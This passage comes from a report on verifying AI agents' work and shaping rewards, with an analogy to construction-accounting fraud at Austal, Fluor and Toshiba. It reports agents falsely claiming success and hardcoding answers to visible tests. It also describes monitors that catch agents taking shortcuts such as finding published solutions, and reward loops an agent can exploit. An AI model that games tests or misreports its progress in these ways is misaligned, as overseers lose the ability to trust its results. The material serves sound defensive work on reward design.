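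The classifier would make a poor reward. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of both classifiers and judges changed in 20% to 25% of cases, and training would automatically favor that kind of rewording.

Judges did better in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84, probably because an obstructed task leaves visible traces such as a failed attempt to open a file. Seeing more evidence did not always help them. On Qwen3-8B's runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 from the final answer alone and 0.72 from the whole transcript. A classifier that used the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, scored 0.91 to 0.93. When the classifier raised an alarm, the system told the agent to check its report against its own record. This reduced Qwen3-8B's false reports under the "don't give up" prompt from 80.9% to 19.7%,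 although the tasks remained undone. Rewarding the agent for a low alarm score is riskier, because training changes the activations the classifier depends on.

Smyth and colleagues avoided much of this trouble by using a model as a judge only for the reading that a program does badly. A program first worked out from the tool records which files the agent had opened. The judge then received that list and the final report, without the transcript, and decided whether the report was candid about the gap.

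### Passing tests is not acceptance

For code, the usual alternative to an unreliable judge is to run tests. Tests take little compute, return the same result each time, and are unaffected by how confidently the agent claims success, but they miss errors in behavior they don't cover.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that matters on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see one set of tests, which tested each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test might use all three in one query. The written specification required the combinations, so correct code would pass both sets.

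Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task, with every model, but their scores on the hidden tests differed. Runs with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap also widened with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, though the fit is loose (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Extra rounds of revision did not eliminate the gap.

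Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it clearly was. One program, for example, stored the answers to the visible tests. But an honest agent that builds each feature properly and makes mistakes connecting them would also show a gap. A reward based on the visible tests gives full credit in both cases.

Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. METR rescaled the agents' results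 to treat 68% as the ceiling. Even then, the automated score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

Maintainers rejected some changes over style or project conventions, and others because they broke different code or did not fix the issue. The agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor would, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, METR also told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helps the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may well have changed.

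Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that tests written for one particular change may require details that other correct solutions lack. In METR's small check of changes that had failed the tests, this happened on 1 issue out of 27. Such errors discourage correct behaviour, but at least they do not reward an agent for work it has not done.

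Whether to reward the merge itself depends on what the maintainers do before merging. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) looked at 387 AI-written changes to build files, which control how a program is assembled. Developers merged 61.4% of them, mostly right after the automated checks passed and without editing anything. Rewarding those merges would often have amounted to rewarding the agent for passing the checks.

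Reviewers who know that an AI wrote the code may have the opposite bias. In a survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For code restructuring, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one, and 21 rated it higher. Their caution may be justified, given METR's results, but a reward that varies with the author's identity is partly noise. Hiding the author from reviewers, as METR did, avoids this.

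### Inspecting the result

Inspection checks the final state without considering the agent's account or the steps it took. The AppWorld checks read the apps' databases, so claiming to have made a payment has no effect if no payment exists. For a refund, the checker can look up the transfer in the payment provider's records. Running the check is easy once somebody has specified the right final state. The main effort is writing that specification, which has to include what should not have changed. Otherwise, an agent that refunds the whole order to return one item will pass.

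Checking only the final state can miss how the agent got there. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who looked at runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench had scored as successes and found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of them. This is a serious gap for a refund agent, because if the customer happened to be eligible, the records look the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility.

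Some results also cannot be checked from the final state alone. In four of the 25 robot tasks in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, success was an event during the attempt, so the verifier had to watch for it. Similarly, a screenshot of a web page cannot show whether a menu opens, so the inspector has to use the page.

### Four verifiers and a moving target

The team behind Alibaba's Qwen models tried several of these methods in training and described the results in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They judge a verifier by three properties: whether it is cheap enough to use at scale, how much of the user's intent it captures, and whether it holds up when a model trains against it. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but capture little of the intent. Model judges are cheap and capture more, but a model can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers capture intent well and hold up under training,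 but they cost too much to use at scale.

The team used tests to check repairs to existing software, but some agents passed them by shortcuts, such as finding the published solution. The team added a monitor that examined each transcript for suspicious access to information and reduced the reward when it found any. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests but set off the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without setting it off rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

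The plain pass rate, which combines the two kinds of pass, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A designer who looked only at test results would have picked the model that cheated more. The improvement may be overstated, because the monitor that counted the shortcuts had also penalized them in training. A pass that used a shortcut the monitor could not recognize would have been counted as clean.

The first judge for web pages looked at source code and screenshots, and models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. Its replacement opened each page in a browser, clicked and typed according to a plan, and gave a judge the recording. The growth in code length then stopped. The earlier judge had ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, although ties may explain part of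 that. Accurate rankings are enough for comparing models, but training rewards one attempt at a time, so it needs the individual verdicts to be right.

The third verifier was the user. The team collected 125,528 working sessions between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each user reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request. This supports treating a complaint as strong evidence and silence as weak evidence, at least among engineers who have to keep working with the code. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one.

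For very long projects, where nobody can write all the tests in advance, the fourth verifier was another agent that explored the finished code and checked it against the specification over several rounds. The team used it to select training examples, which worked better than random ones. This modest result does not show that the agent would remain reliable if used directly as a reward.

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the verifier has to change along with the model. The team therefore kept updating its monitor. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent studied fresh transcripts for new shortcuts and added them to the list. In the run without a monitor, the test pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of clean solutions dropped sharply, which is good evidence that a verifier can become less effective as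 training continues.

The evidence does not show that every verifier weakens as models improve. A check that a sum is correct does not weaken as the model gets better at sums. SpecBench also found smaller gaps in stronger models, which seems to be evidence against the claim. The two findings are compatible if training against a verifier weakens it more than the model's ability does. The models in SpecBench tried to pass the visible tests within a task, but no reward from those tests changed their weights.

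### A checking procedure

The following procedure is this text's own synthesis. It uses the coding and refund agents from earlier as examples.

1. Describe the required state before training starts, including what must stay the same. For the refund, that means the right amount in the right account, one transfer only, and no change to other orders. If the route matters, list the required steps as well.
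2. Try the check on cases with known answers. It should reject the untouched starting state and accept a correct solution. The Qwen team validated its coding tests this way. A plausible but wrong solution is worth adding, since a check can pass the first two trials and still be shallow.
3. Make the agent end with an explicit statement of success or failure. Treat a missing statement as a false claim, unless a time or step limit cut the attempt short. Otherwise an agent can avoid the penalty for overclaiming by leaving things out, as many of the reviewing agents did.
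4. End the agent's access, let pending operations finish, and only then inspect. A check made while the agent can still act may record a state that the agent later changes. How long the result must then last is a separate decision.
5. Get the facts from a source that the agent cannot write to. Look up the refund with the payment provider, using a separate account. Run the code in a fresh copy of the project with the original tests, plus hidden ones that combine features.
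6. Use a model or a person only for what remains, such as whether the code is readable or an exception was reasonable. Give them the established facts and the work itself. Leave out the agent's commentary and, if possible, its identity.

The reward can score the result and the agent's report separately. Suppose a verified result earns 1 regardless of the report, a correct claim of success adds 0.1, a false one subtracts 0.3, and an admission of failure adds nothing. An agent that believes it has succeeded with probability p gains from claiming success only when 0.1p exceeds 0.3(1 − p), or when p is above 75%. An agent that does no work and admits failure receives 0, so it can't earn reward through honesty alone.

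Expert review is too expensive for every attempt, but reviewing a random sample will show how far to trust the cheaper checks. If maintainers examine 200 of the changes that passed and reject 30, then about 15% of passing changes are bad, give or take 5 points. Maintainers have to review a new sample after each stretch of training. If the pass rate and the maintainers' rejection rate rise together, the agent is learning to pass the checks faster than it is learning to do the task, and the designer should replace the checks before training continues.

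## Percentage-of-completion accounting and how its estimates were gamed

A warship takes years to build, but its builder has to publish accounts every year, before there is a finished ship to inspect. Under the percentage-of-completion method, the builder records part of the contract price as revenue in each period, in proportion to how much of the work it estimates it has done. That estimate depends on a forecast of the total cost, which the builder's own staff usually make.

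### When unfinished work counts

Paragraph 35 of IFRS 15 tells a company to record revenue over time if any one of three conditions holds:

- The customer uses up the benefit as the company works, as with office cleaning.
- The company creates or improves something that the customer controls throughout, such as an extension to the customer's own building.
- The company makes something that it could not readily put to another use, and it has a right to payment for the work done so far if the customer cancels.

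In March 2018, the IASB's interpretations committee applied the third condition to a developer that sold a flat before building it. The buyer paid 10% at the start and could cancel at any time during construction. If the buyer cancelled, the developer would try to resell the flat, and the buyer would owe only the shortfall from the original price. For example, if the buyer of a $300,000 flat cancelled when it was half built and the developer resold it for $290,000, the buyer would owe $10,000, far less than the value of half a flat. The committee concluded that the developer had no right to payment for its work to date, so it had to record the sale at a single point in time.

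By analogy, a designer deciding whether to give an agent partial credit could ask whether the user would have something useful if the agent stopped now. Half of a database migration would not qualify, because nobody can use it until the rest is done. The analogy is weakest for the third condition, which depends on a legal duty to pay that has no equivalent in training.

### Spending is not the same as progress

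Paragraphs B14 to B19 of the standard describe two ways to measure progress. Output measures count what the customer has received, such as units delivered, milestones reached or a surveyor's valuation. Input measures count what the company has put in, such as labour hours, machine hours or costs. Output measures are closer to what the customer cares about, but they can be hard to observe partway through a job. Costs are already in the company's ledger, but a company can spend money without getting closer to completion.

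Under the guidance, companies must therefore leave out the cost of unexpected waste and follow a special rule for expensive parts that are on site but not yet installed. Suppose a builder will renovate an office block for 100 and expects to spend 30 on lifts and 50 on everything else. In the first year the lifts arrive, the customer takes control of them, and the builder spends 10 on other work. If all costs count, the builder has spent 40 of 80, so the job looks half done and shows a profit of 10. Under the special rule, the builder records revenue of 30 for the lifts, equal to their cost, with no profit. The other work is 20% done (10 of 50), so the builder also records 20% of the remaining price of 70, or 14. Total revenue is 44 and profit is 4.

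An agent's tool calls and tokens are also input measures, so rewarding them would be like counting the lifts as half the renovation.

The IASB requires a company to use the same method to measure progress on similar work and to remeasure progress at the end of every period. If a company cannot reasonably measure progress early in a contract but expects to recover its costs, it records revenue equal to those costs, and therefore no profit, until it can measure progress.

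### How a low estimate creates profit

The most common input measure compares costs:

progress = cost so far ÷ estimated total cost

revenue so far = price × progress

Accountants call the estimated total cost the estimate at completion. It is what the company has already spent, which an auditor can check against invoices, plus a forecast of the remaining cost.

Suppose the contract price is 100 and the company has spent 40. If it estimates a total cost of 80, the job counts as 50% complete, revenue is 50 and profit is 10. If the honest estimate is 100, the same work and spending count as 40% complete, revenue is 40 and there is no profit.

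The company must later reverse the false profit of 10 by recording a loss. When an estimate changes, the company recalculates revenue for the whole contract to date and records the entire difference in the current period, which accountants call a cumulative catch-up. The table shows the same contract over three years, with true costs of 40, 30 and 30.

| Estimate used | Profit in year 1 | Profit in year 2 | Profit in year 3 | Total |
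|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 in year 1, then 100 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 in year 1, 84 in year 2, then 100 | +10 | +3.3 | −13.3 | 0 |

In the third case, the company raises its estimate in year 2, but by too little, so it avoids reporting a loss that year and reports a larger one later. Total profit is zero in every case because the contract fixes the price and the company eventually records every cost. A reward for reported progress does not correct itself like this unless the designer deducts any excess reward given earlier.

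An outdated cost estimate can make overspending look like success. Suppose the company planned to spend 40 on the first half of the job but spends 50. If it leaves its total cost estimate at 80, the formula gives progress of 62.5% and a profit of 12.5, compared with 10 if it had stayed on budget.

When the estimated total cost exceeds the price, the company must record the whole expected loss at once instead of spreading it over the contract. The international standard IAS 37 sets this rule for "onerous" contracts, and American rules for construction contracts have a similar requirement. If the price is 100 and the company has spent 40, an honest estimate of 120 requires it to show a loss of 20 immediately, while a false estimate of 80 would let it show a profit of 10.

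The loss rule protects investors, but it also strengthens the motive to hide bad news. When 40 has been spent and the forecast total cost is just under 100, raising the forecast by 1 lowers profit by about 0.4. Once the forecast passes 100, raising it by 1 lowers profit by the full 1.

### Why accountants do not simply wait

A company could avoid most of these problems by recording nothing until it delivers. A shipyard with a single four-year contract, priced at 100 and with costs of 80 spread evenly, would then report no profit for three years and 20 in the fourth. Under percentage of completion it would report 5 each year, which describes a steadily busy yard much better.

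Waiting also makes the year-end temptation larger, because a week's delay in delivery can move the whole 20 into another year. Under percentage of completion, the same delay moves only a small amount. A company that waits still needs a forecast, because it has to record an expected loss as soon as it sees one.

There is less reason to use percentage-of-completion accounting at a company with hundreds of short contracts. Some finish every week, so waiting for completion still gives a fairly smooth record. Much of agent training is similar, with thousands of attempts that each last minutes or hours, and a designer can usually wait for them to finish. An agent that works for weeks on one project is closer to the shipyard. Even then, the shipyard's investors want early figures to judge the business, while an agent in training needs them because it learns little from a single late reward.

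### Austal's "challenges"

Austal USA, the Alabama subsidiary of the Australian shipbuilder Austal, builds combat ships for the US Navy. It pleaded guilty in August 2024 to securities fraud and to obstructing a federal audit, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Navy Shipbuilder Pleads Guilty to Financial Accounting Fraud Scheme*. From about 2013 to July 2016, it had artificially lowered the estimates at completion for several ships.

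The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2023), filed in a civil case against the yard's president, its director of financial analysis and the director of its combat-ship programme, gives the most detailed account. The details below are allegations unless they come from the company's plea.

The yard had bid too low. Each ship needed more than twice as much aluminium sheet as planned, and the yard had to pay for the hours spent teaching new staff to weld it. The employee who calculated material costs, whom the SEC calls the Material Manager, included the increases in her estimates. Her superiors told her to take them out, sometimes handing her replacement numbers on sticky notes. In an email to herself in April 2013, she wrote that she needed "the board numbers" to know what she had to hit.

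The reductions appeared in the estimates as "management challenges" or "program challenges", which sound like savings targets. For example, material costs for one ship had risen by at least $2 million, and a slide from August 2013 offset the increase with a $2 million challenge, without explaining where the savings would come from. The Justice Department calls these entries "false plug numbers", meaning figures chosen to produce a desired total.

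The director of financial analysis estimated labour using a "learning curve". Workers get faster with practice, and manufacturers often assume that labour per unit falls to 90% of its earlier level each time total output doubles. According to the SEC, the yard instead assumed that each ship would need 90% of the hours of the ship before it. The last of the 11 ships then on the yard's books would therefore need about 35% of the first ship's hours, compared with about 69% under the usual assumption. In October 2015 a new programme director produced estimates that were hundreds of thousands of hours higher, and wrote that they were "ugly as it relates to EBIT" (earnings before interest and tax, the profit figure that investors watched). A vice president replied that the president wanted to keep the 90% figure "as worst case".

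The yard also sent monthly cost estimates to the Navy, and those were higher. The SEC recalculated Austal's profit with the Navy's figures.

| Period | Navy estimates minus reported estimates ($m) | Profit reported ($m) | Analysts' forecast ($m) | Profit using Navy estimates ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year to December 2013 | 38 | 22.8 | 20.7 | 8.3 |
| Year to June 2014 | 58 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 28.0 |
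| Half-year to December 2014 | 104 | 27.5 | 27.7 | 10.5 |
| Year to June 2015 | 96 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 41.9 |
| Half-year to December 2015 | 142 | 21.1 | 23.3 | −5.2 |

Reported profit stayed close to the analysts' forecast throughout, while the gap between the two sets of estimates nearly quadrupled. A company that has overstated its progress once has to overstate it by more to lift profit again. The gap narrowed slightly in the first half of 2015. The overstatement for the full year ($14 million) was smaller than for its first six months ($17 million), so the accounts for January to June must have looked slightly worse than they should have.

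The Navy's figures are not a neutral benchmark, because the yard could use high estimates to explain delays and support requests for extra money. The SEC treats this as a reason for the yard to be accurate with the Navy, but it could also have been a reason to exaggerate. Later events favour the SEC's view. By May 2016, the yard had already committed to costs on six ships that were well above its estimates for them.

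The method eventually stopped working, because an estimate at completion cannot be lower than the money already spent. By April 2015, the president wanted a challenge for the first of the ships that was larger than the entire remaining forecast for its materials, so the yard had to accept a higher estimate. In July 2016, Austal announced a write-back of US$115 million. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2023), Austal told investors that "too much revenue and profit was attributed to work already completed". Austal presented the write-back as a change of estimate after a review and did not mention any earlier misstatement.

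### The person who supplies the denominator

At the yard, the people responsible for the work also controlled the forecast used to measure it. The programme director ran construction and approved the cost information that went to the finance department. The director of financial analysis finalized the estimates and handled the budget they had to meet. The president was responsible for both the ships and the accounts. All three received bonuses tied to the yard's profit, and the president's $80,000 bonus for the 2014 financial year depended solely on its profit margin. The SEC is seeking the return of gains from the alleged scheme. Former executives of the builder Granite Construction similarly agreed to return bonuses in 2022.

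Outside auditors depended on the same people for information, so they did not solve the problem. When the auditor asked in 2014 how the yard made its estimates, the managers allegedly explained the process using a transport ship, a type to which they had applied no challenges. Some project managers had noted on their sign-off sheets that the estimates left out certain costs, and senior managers told them to stop. The president also signed letters telling the auditor that all contract estimates were management's best.

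Austal USA agreed to a criminal fine of $24 million. Under the sentencing guidelines the fine would have been about $74 million, but the company showed that it could not pay that much. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2024) says that the value of Austal's shares was inflated by more than $48 million, and that the yard's president and chief financial officer personally conducted the scheme. The chief financial officer has died. The president and the other two executives were still awaiting trial on criminal charges in August 2024, and the SEC (2024) said its own case against them was ongoing. The company's plea does not establish the guilt of any of the three.

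An agent that reports its own percentage of completion is in much the same position as the yard's managers. If it has run 40 steps and forecasts 10 more, it reports that it is 80% done, and it could raise that figure without doing any more work by forecasting fewer remaining steps. According to the SEC, the managers knew a more accurate number, but an agent could make a forecast that is too low without knowing a better one.

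### Fluor's forecasts and Toshiba's contracts

Fluor, a Texas engineering and construction company, also got its estimates wrong, but there is less evidence that it did so deliberately. The SEC (2023) found that Fluor had bid for two large fixed-price projects using overly optimistic estimates of cost and time. The projects then ran over budget by growing amounts. Fluor left some costs that it knew about, or should have known about, out of its forecasts, and so delayed recording losses on both projects.

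On one project, Fluor also counted revenue from change orders that the customer had not approved, including some it had not yet submitted and others the customer had already rejected. A change order alters the work or the price partway through a contract. Counting unapproved ones inflates the price instead of lowering the estimated cost. Suppose a company has spent 40 on a contract priced at 100 and expects a total cost of 110. It must record the loss of 10 at once. If it adds a rejected change order worth 20, the price becomes 120, revenue to date becomes 43.6, and the company reports a profit to date of 3.6 instead of the loss. Under IFRS 15, a company must normally keep using the existing contract until both sides have approved the change, although a change can be binding before they settle its price.

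The errors on one project inflated Fluor's net earnings by as much as 37% in reports covering 2016 to early 2019. Errors on the other project inflated them by 22% in one quarter of 2018. Fluor restated its accounts in 2020 and later paid a $14.5 million penalty, while five current and former officers and employees paid between $15,000 and $25,000 each. All settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's case concerned failures in controls, record-keeping and reporting, and the SEC did not allege in its announcement that Fluor set out to deceive investors.

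In July 2015, an independent committee appointed by Toshiba, the Japanese electronics and engineering group, reported that the company had overstated its pre-tax profit by ¥151.8 billion between April 2008 and December 2014. Long contracts under percentage-of-completion accounting made up ¥47.7 billion of this, or 31%. On several infrastructure projects, staff had understated total costs or delayed recording losses they already expected.

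A larger part, ¥59.2 billion or 39%, came from trading in parts for personal computers. Toshiba sold parts to the manufacturers that assembled its computers at prices far above cost, and immediately counted the mark-up towards its profit. It later bought the finished computers back at prices that included the mark-up. This scheme did not need a forecast of total cost, so stricter rules on estimates would not have prevented it.

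The committee found that senior managers at Toshiba had pressed divisions to meet profit targets, which the company called "challenges". Austal's yard used the same word for the accounting entry that raised reported profit. Such pressure helps explain why false estimates appear in several parts of a company at once, but it does not show that any particular estimate is false.

### Telling fraud from optimism and honest error

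A forecast can be wrong because nobody could have predicted what happened, because the forecaster was too optimistic, or because the forecaster hid a more accurate estimate. All three can produce the same figure in the accounts. The size of the eventual loss doesn't show which occurred, because a storm can make an honest forecast badly wrong and a fraudulent one may miss by only a few per cent.

Under accounting rules, the treatment of a revised estimate depends on what the company knew when it made the original one. IAS 8, the international standard on estimates, requires companies to use the "latest available, reliable information". If new information arrives, the company changes its estimate and records the effect in the current period. If it ignored or misused information it already had, the earlier accounts contained an error, and the company has to correct them if the error is material.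 Fluor restated its earlier years, while Austal took the whole write-back in 2016 as a change of estimate. Prosecutors object to Austal's choice because they say its executives had known about the rising costs since 2013.

It is easier to prove that a company knew its estimate was wrong if it gave different numbers to different people. An optimistic manager gives everyone the same low figure and acts on it, for example by ordering too little aluminium and hiring too few welders. Austal's yard gave the Navy one estimate and its parent company another, which is hard to explain as optimism. The yard's best defence would be that the two estimates served different purposes, and it would need a written reason for each difference.

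An honest forecaster estimates the cost first and then calculates the profit. The Material Manager's emails describe starting with a profit target and fitting the estimate to it. Savings targets are not suspicious in themselves, and a manager can reasonably lower a forecast because a supplier has agreed to a discount, but the reduction should come with a specific saving, a date and a person responsible for it. A reduction that equals that month's cost increase and has no saving behind it is much stronger evidence of manipulation. Statistical patterns, such as profits that repeatedly land just above a target, can help an investigator decide where to look but cannot establish what anyone knew.

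Concealment is the clearest sign of fraud, but it usually comes to light last. Fluor's case is harder to classify because the available information changed over time. Its bids may have been sincere, since a company knows little about a project before it starts. After the overruns began, the same optimistic estimates conflicted with evidence that Fluor had or should have had. A company that "should have known" may have been careless or deceitful, and the SEC could bring its case without deciding which.

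Some disagreements about estimates involve no accusation. In its half-year results, Austal (2026) disclosed that its auditor, Deloitte, had qualified its review because it wanted more evidence for the company's judgements about contractual relief on certain shipbuilding programmes. Austal considered its evidence sufficient. A qualified review warns investors about an estimate before anyone knows whether it is right. The yard's auditors had no chance to give such a warning a decade earlier.

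A designer who uses forecasts in training needs to handle each kind of error differently. Random errors largely average out over many attempts. The designer can measure steady optimism and correct for it, for example by multiplying new forecasts by 1.25 if past jobs took 25% more steps than forecast. But this correction fails once the agent's reward depends on its forecast, because training can push the forecast down further to offset the correction. The forecast should therefore come from a separate model or program that is not rewarded for low forecasts. It should also draw on evidence that the agent cannot edit, because an independent estimator that relies on the agent's own summary has the same problem the yard's auditors had.

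## Rewarding partial progress in reinforcement learning

The weakness of a single late reward is easiest to see in training methods that compare each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all earn 0, so none beats the average and the weights don't change. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* that, with eight attempts per group, this wastes 66% of groups at a success rate of 5% and 92% at 1%. The agent learns a little more from a group with one success, but the seven failures all get the same negative score, whether they nearly succeeded or never got started.

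In one example, a model made eight attempts to rebuild a retailer's data warehouse. Two attempts submitted incomplete work, five ran out of text budget, and one built the whole warehouse but never submitted it. If only a correct submission earns a reward, all eight score 0. The obvious remedy is to reward partial progress.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it received a reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and no penalty on the rest.

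Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward therefore earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the pair earns 1. After a little over 100 such pairs, an agent going back and forth has earned more than one that went straight to the goal, and it can continue indefinitely.

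*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a football version in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it and back away repeatedly. In both cases, the agent earns reward for making progress and loses none for undoing it.

### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns the usual reward plus

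F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Adding rewards to guide learning is called shaping, so this method is potential-based shaping. Over three steps, with later bonuses discounted as usual, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it enters state s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves. The same happens at s₂, so only the first and last states count. For an episode of T steps, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the new return G′ in terms of the old return G:

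G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's choices cannot affect the starting state. If they also cannot affect the term γ^T Φ(s_T), the bonus changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change their ranking. In an endless task with γ below 1, that term approaches zero as T grows, provided Φ is bounded. Episodes that end need an extra rule, described below.

Ng and colleagues proved that under these conditions a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. Their proof shows that the bonus subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action available in state s, so the best action stays the best and a nearly optimal one stays nearly optimal. They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

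The theorem holds for any Φ, including a foolish one, because it concerns which policies are best and not how quickly an agent finds them. Speed depends on how well Φ reflects the prospects of each state. In one of their experiments, an agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. As Klassen presents it, the potential was

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of stages the agent has completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed. If t is 10, the score is −9 at the start and −5 after two flags. This Φ is a forecast of the remaining work with a minus sign, so it plays much the same part as the forecast of remaining cost in a builder's accounts.

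Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, the bonus has the same effect as giving the agent Φ as its first guess at how good each state is. If Φ is bad, the agent can correct that guess through experience, though this may take a long time.

Shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward. If training rewards a support agent for closing tickets, adding a perfect measure of progress will still teach it to close tickets rather than solve them.

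### Doing the same item twice

Suppose a coding agent has to make four failing tests pass. It earns a reward of 1 if all four pass at the end, and γ is 1. One designer adds a plain bonus of 0.2 whenever a test goes from failing to passing. Another uses shaping, with Φ equal to 0.2 times the number of passing tests. The agent fixes one test, then repeatedly removes the fix and restores it.

| Step | Tests passing | Plain bonus | Shaping bonus |
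|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the first test | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Remove the fix | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Restore the fix | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Remove it again | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | +0.4 | 0 |

If the agent has 64 steps, the plain bonus lets it collect 6.4 this way, compared with 1.8 for fixing all four tests and finishing. Without a step limit, it could collect an unlimited amount. Under shaping, the agent earns nothing from the cycle, however often it repeats it.

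Giving the plain bonus only once per test would end the cycle, but the agent would still keep its reward for work it later undoes. An agent that fixes each test by breaking the previous one would collect all four bonuses, 0.8 in total, and leave only one test passing. Shaping would give the same agent a total of 0.2.

The cancellation also requires the bonus and the return to use the same γ, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states explicitly. At γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.198 for fixing the test and loses 0.2 for removing the fix a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.198. If the designer leaves γ out of the bonus but still discounts the return, the agent gains 0.2 for the fix and loses 0.198, after discounting, for removing it. The agent then gains a net 0.002 from each cycle, discounted according to when the cycle happens.

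### Why the final state must score zero

Shaping normally removes each state's score at the next step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the last state has no next step, so its score stays in the total unless it is zero. Grześ identified the resulting problem in 2017. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that developers commonly divide training into episodes of limited length, which can stop in states with any score, and the guarantee then fails. Grześ proposed setting the score, Φ, to 0 in every final state.

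The four tests show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the agent can choose between two approaches. A cautious fix always makes three tests pass but never the fourth. An ambitious rewrite makes all four pass 30% of the time and none the rest of the time.

| | Expected reward for finishing | Total if the final state keeps its score | Total if the final score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
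| Ambitious | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 | 0.3 |

If the final state keeps its score, training favours the approach that never completes the task. Setting the final score to zero subtracts 0.6 from every cautious attempt and 0.8 from every successful rewrite, so training favours the ambitious approach again. The same deduction has to apply when the agent runs out of time, or the agent could gain by stalling in a high-scoring state. A model that learns Φ from data won't necessarily give final states a score of zero, so the designer must set those scores to zero, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

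The rule can give a positive reward for a failure. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent fetching coffee can break a decoration, which ends the episode in failure, and it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0 on that step. The earlier states had scores of −0.9 and −1.0, so moving to any final state, good or bad, raises the score to zero. The shaping total is the same for every policy, so breaking the decoration is no more attractive than before, but a designer who read only that line of the reward log would think it was.

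### A provisional entry that has to reverse

This report likens shaping to a provisional entry in a company's accounts. If a builder forecasts costs too low, it records a profit early and later has to reverse it as a loss. Similarly, suppose a scorer rates an attempt at 0.8 when its real progress is 0.3, corrects the rating a few steps later, and the attempt then fails. At γ = 1, the bonuses are +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, which add up to zero, so the inflated estimate brings no lasting gain.

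In the accounts, actual costs eventually force the reversal, whereas in shaping the designer's rule about the final state forces it, even if the scorer never detects its mistake.

The comparison is weaker on who bears the loss. A manager whose bonus depends on annual profit may have spent the bonus before the entry is reversed. In training, the agent bears the loss only if the method assigns the later deduction to the action that inflated the score. If a designer credits each step with only its own change in score, the inflating step still receives 0.8 and some later step receives the deduction.

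The cancellation does not require Φ to be accurate, so it holds even when the agent can influence the score. Suppose Φ depends on a progress file that the agent can edit. Writing "90% done" in the file raises the score, but the agent loses that gain when the episode ends. The edit is still harmful because the score no longer guides the agent toward useful work.

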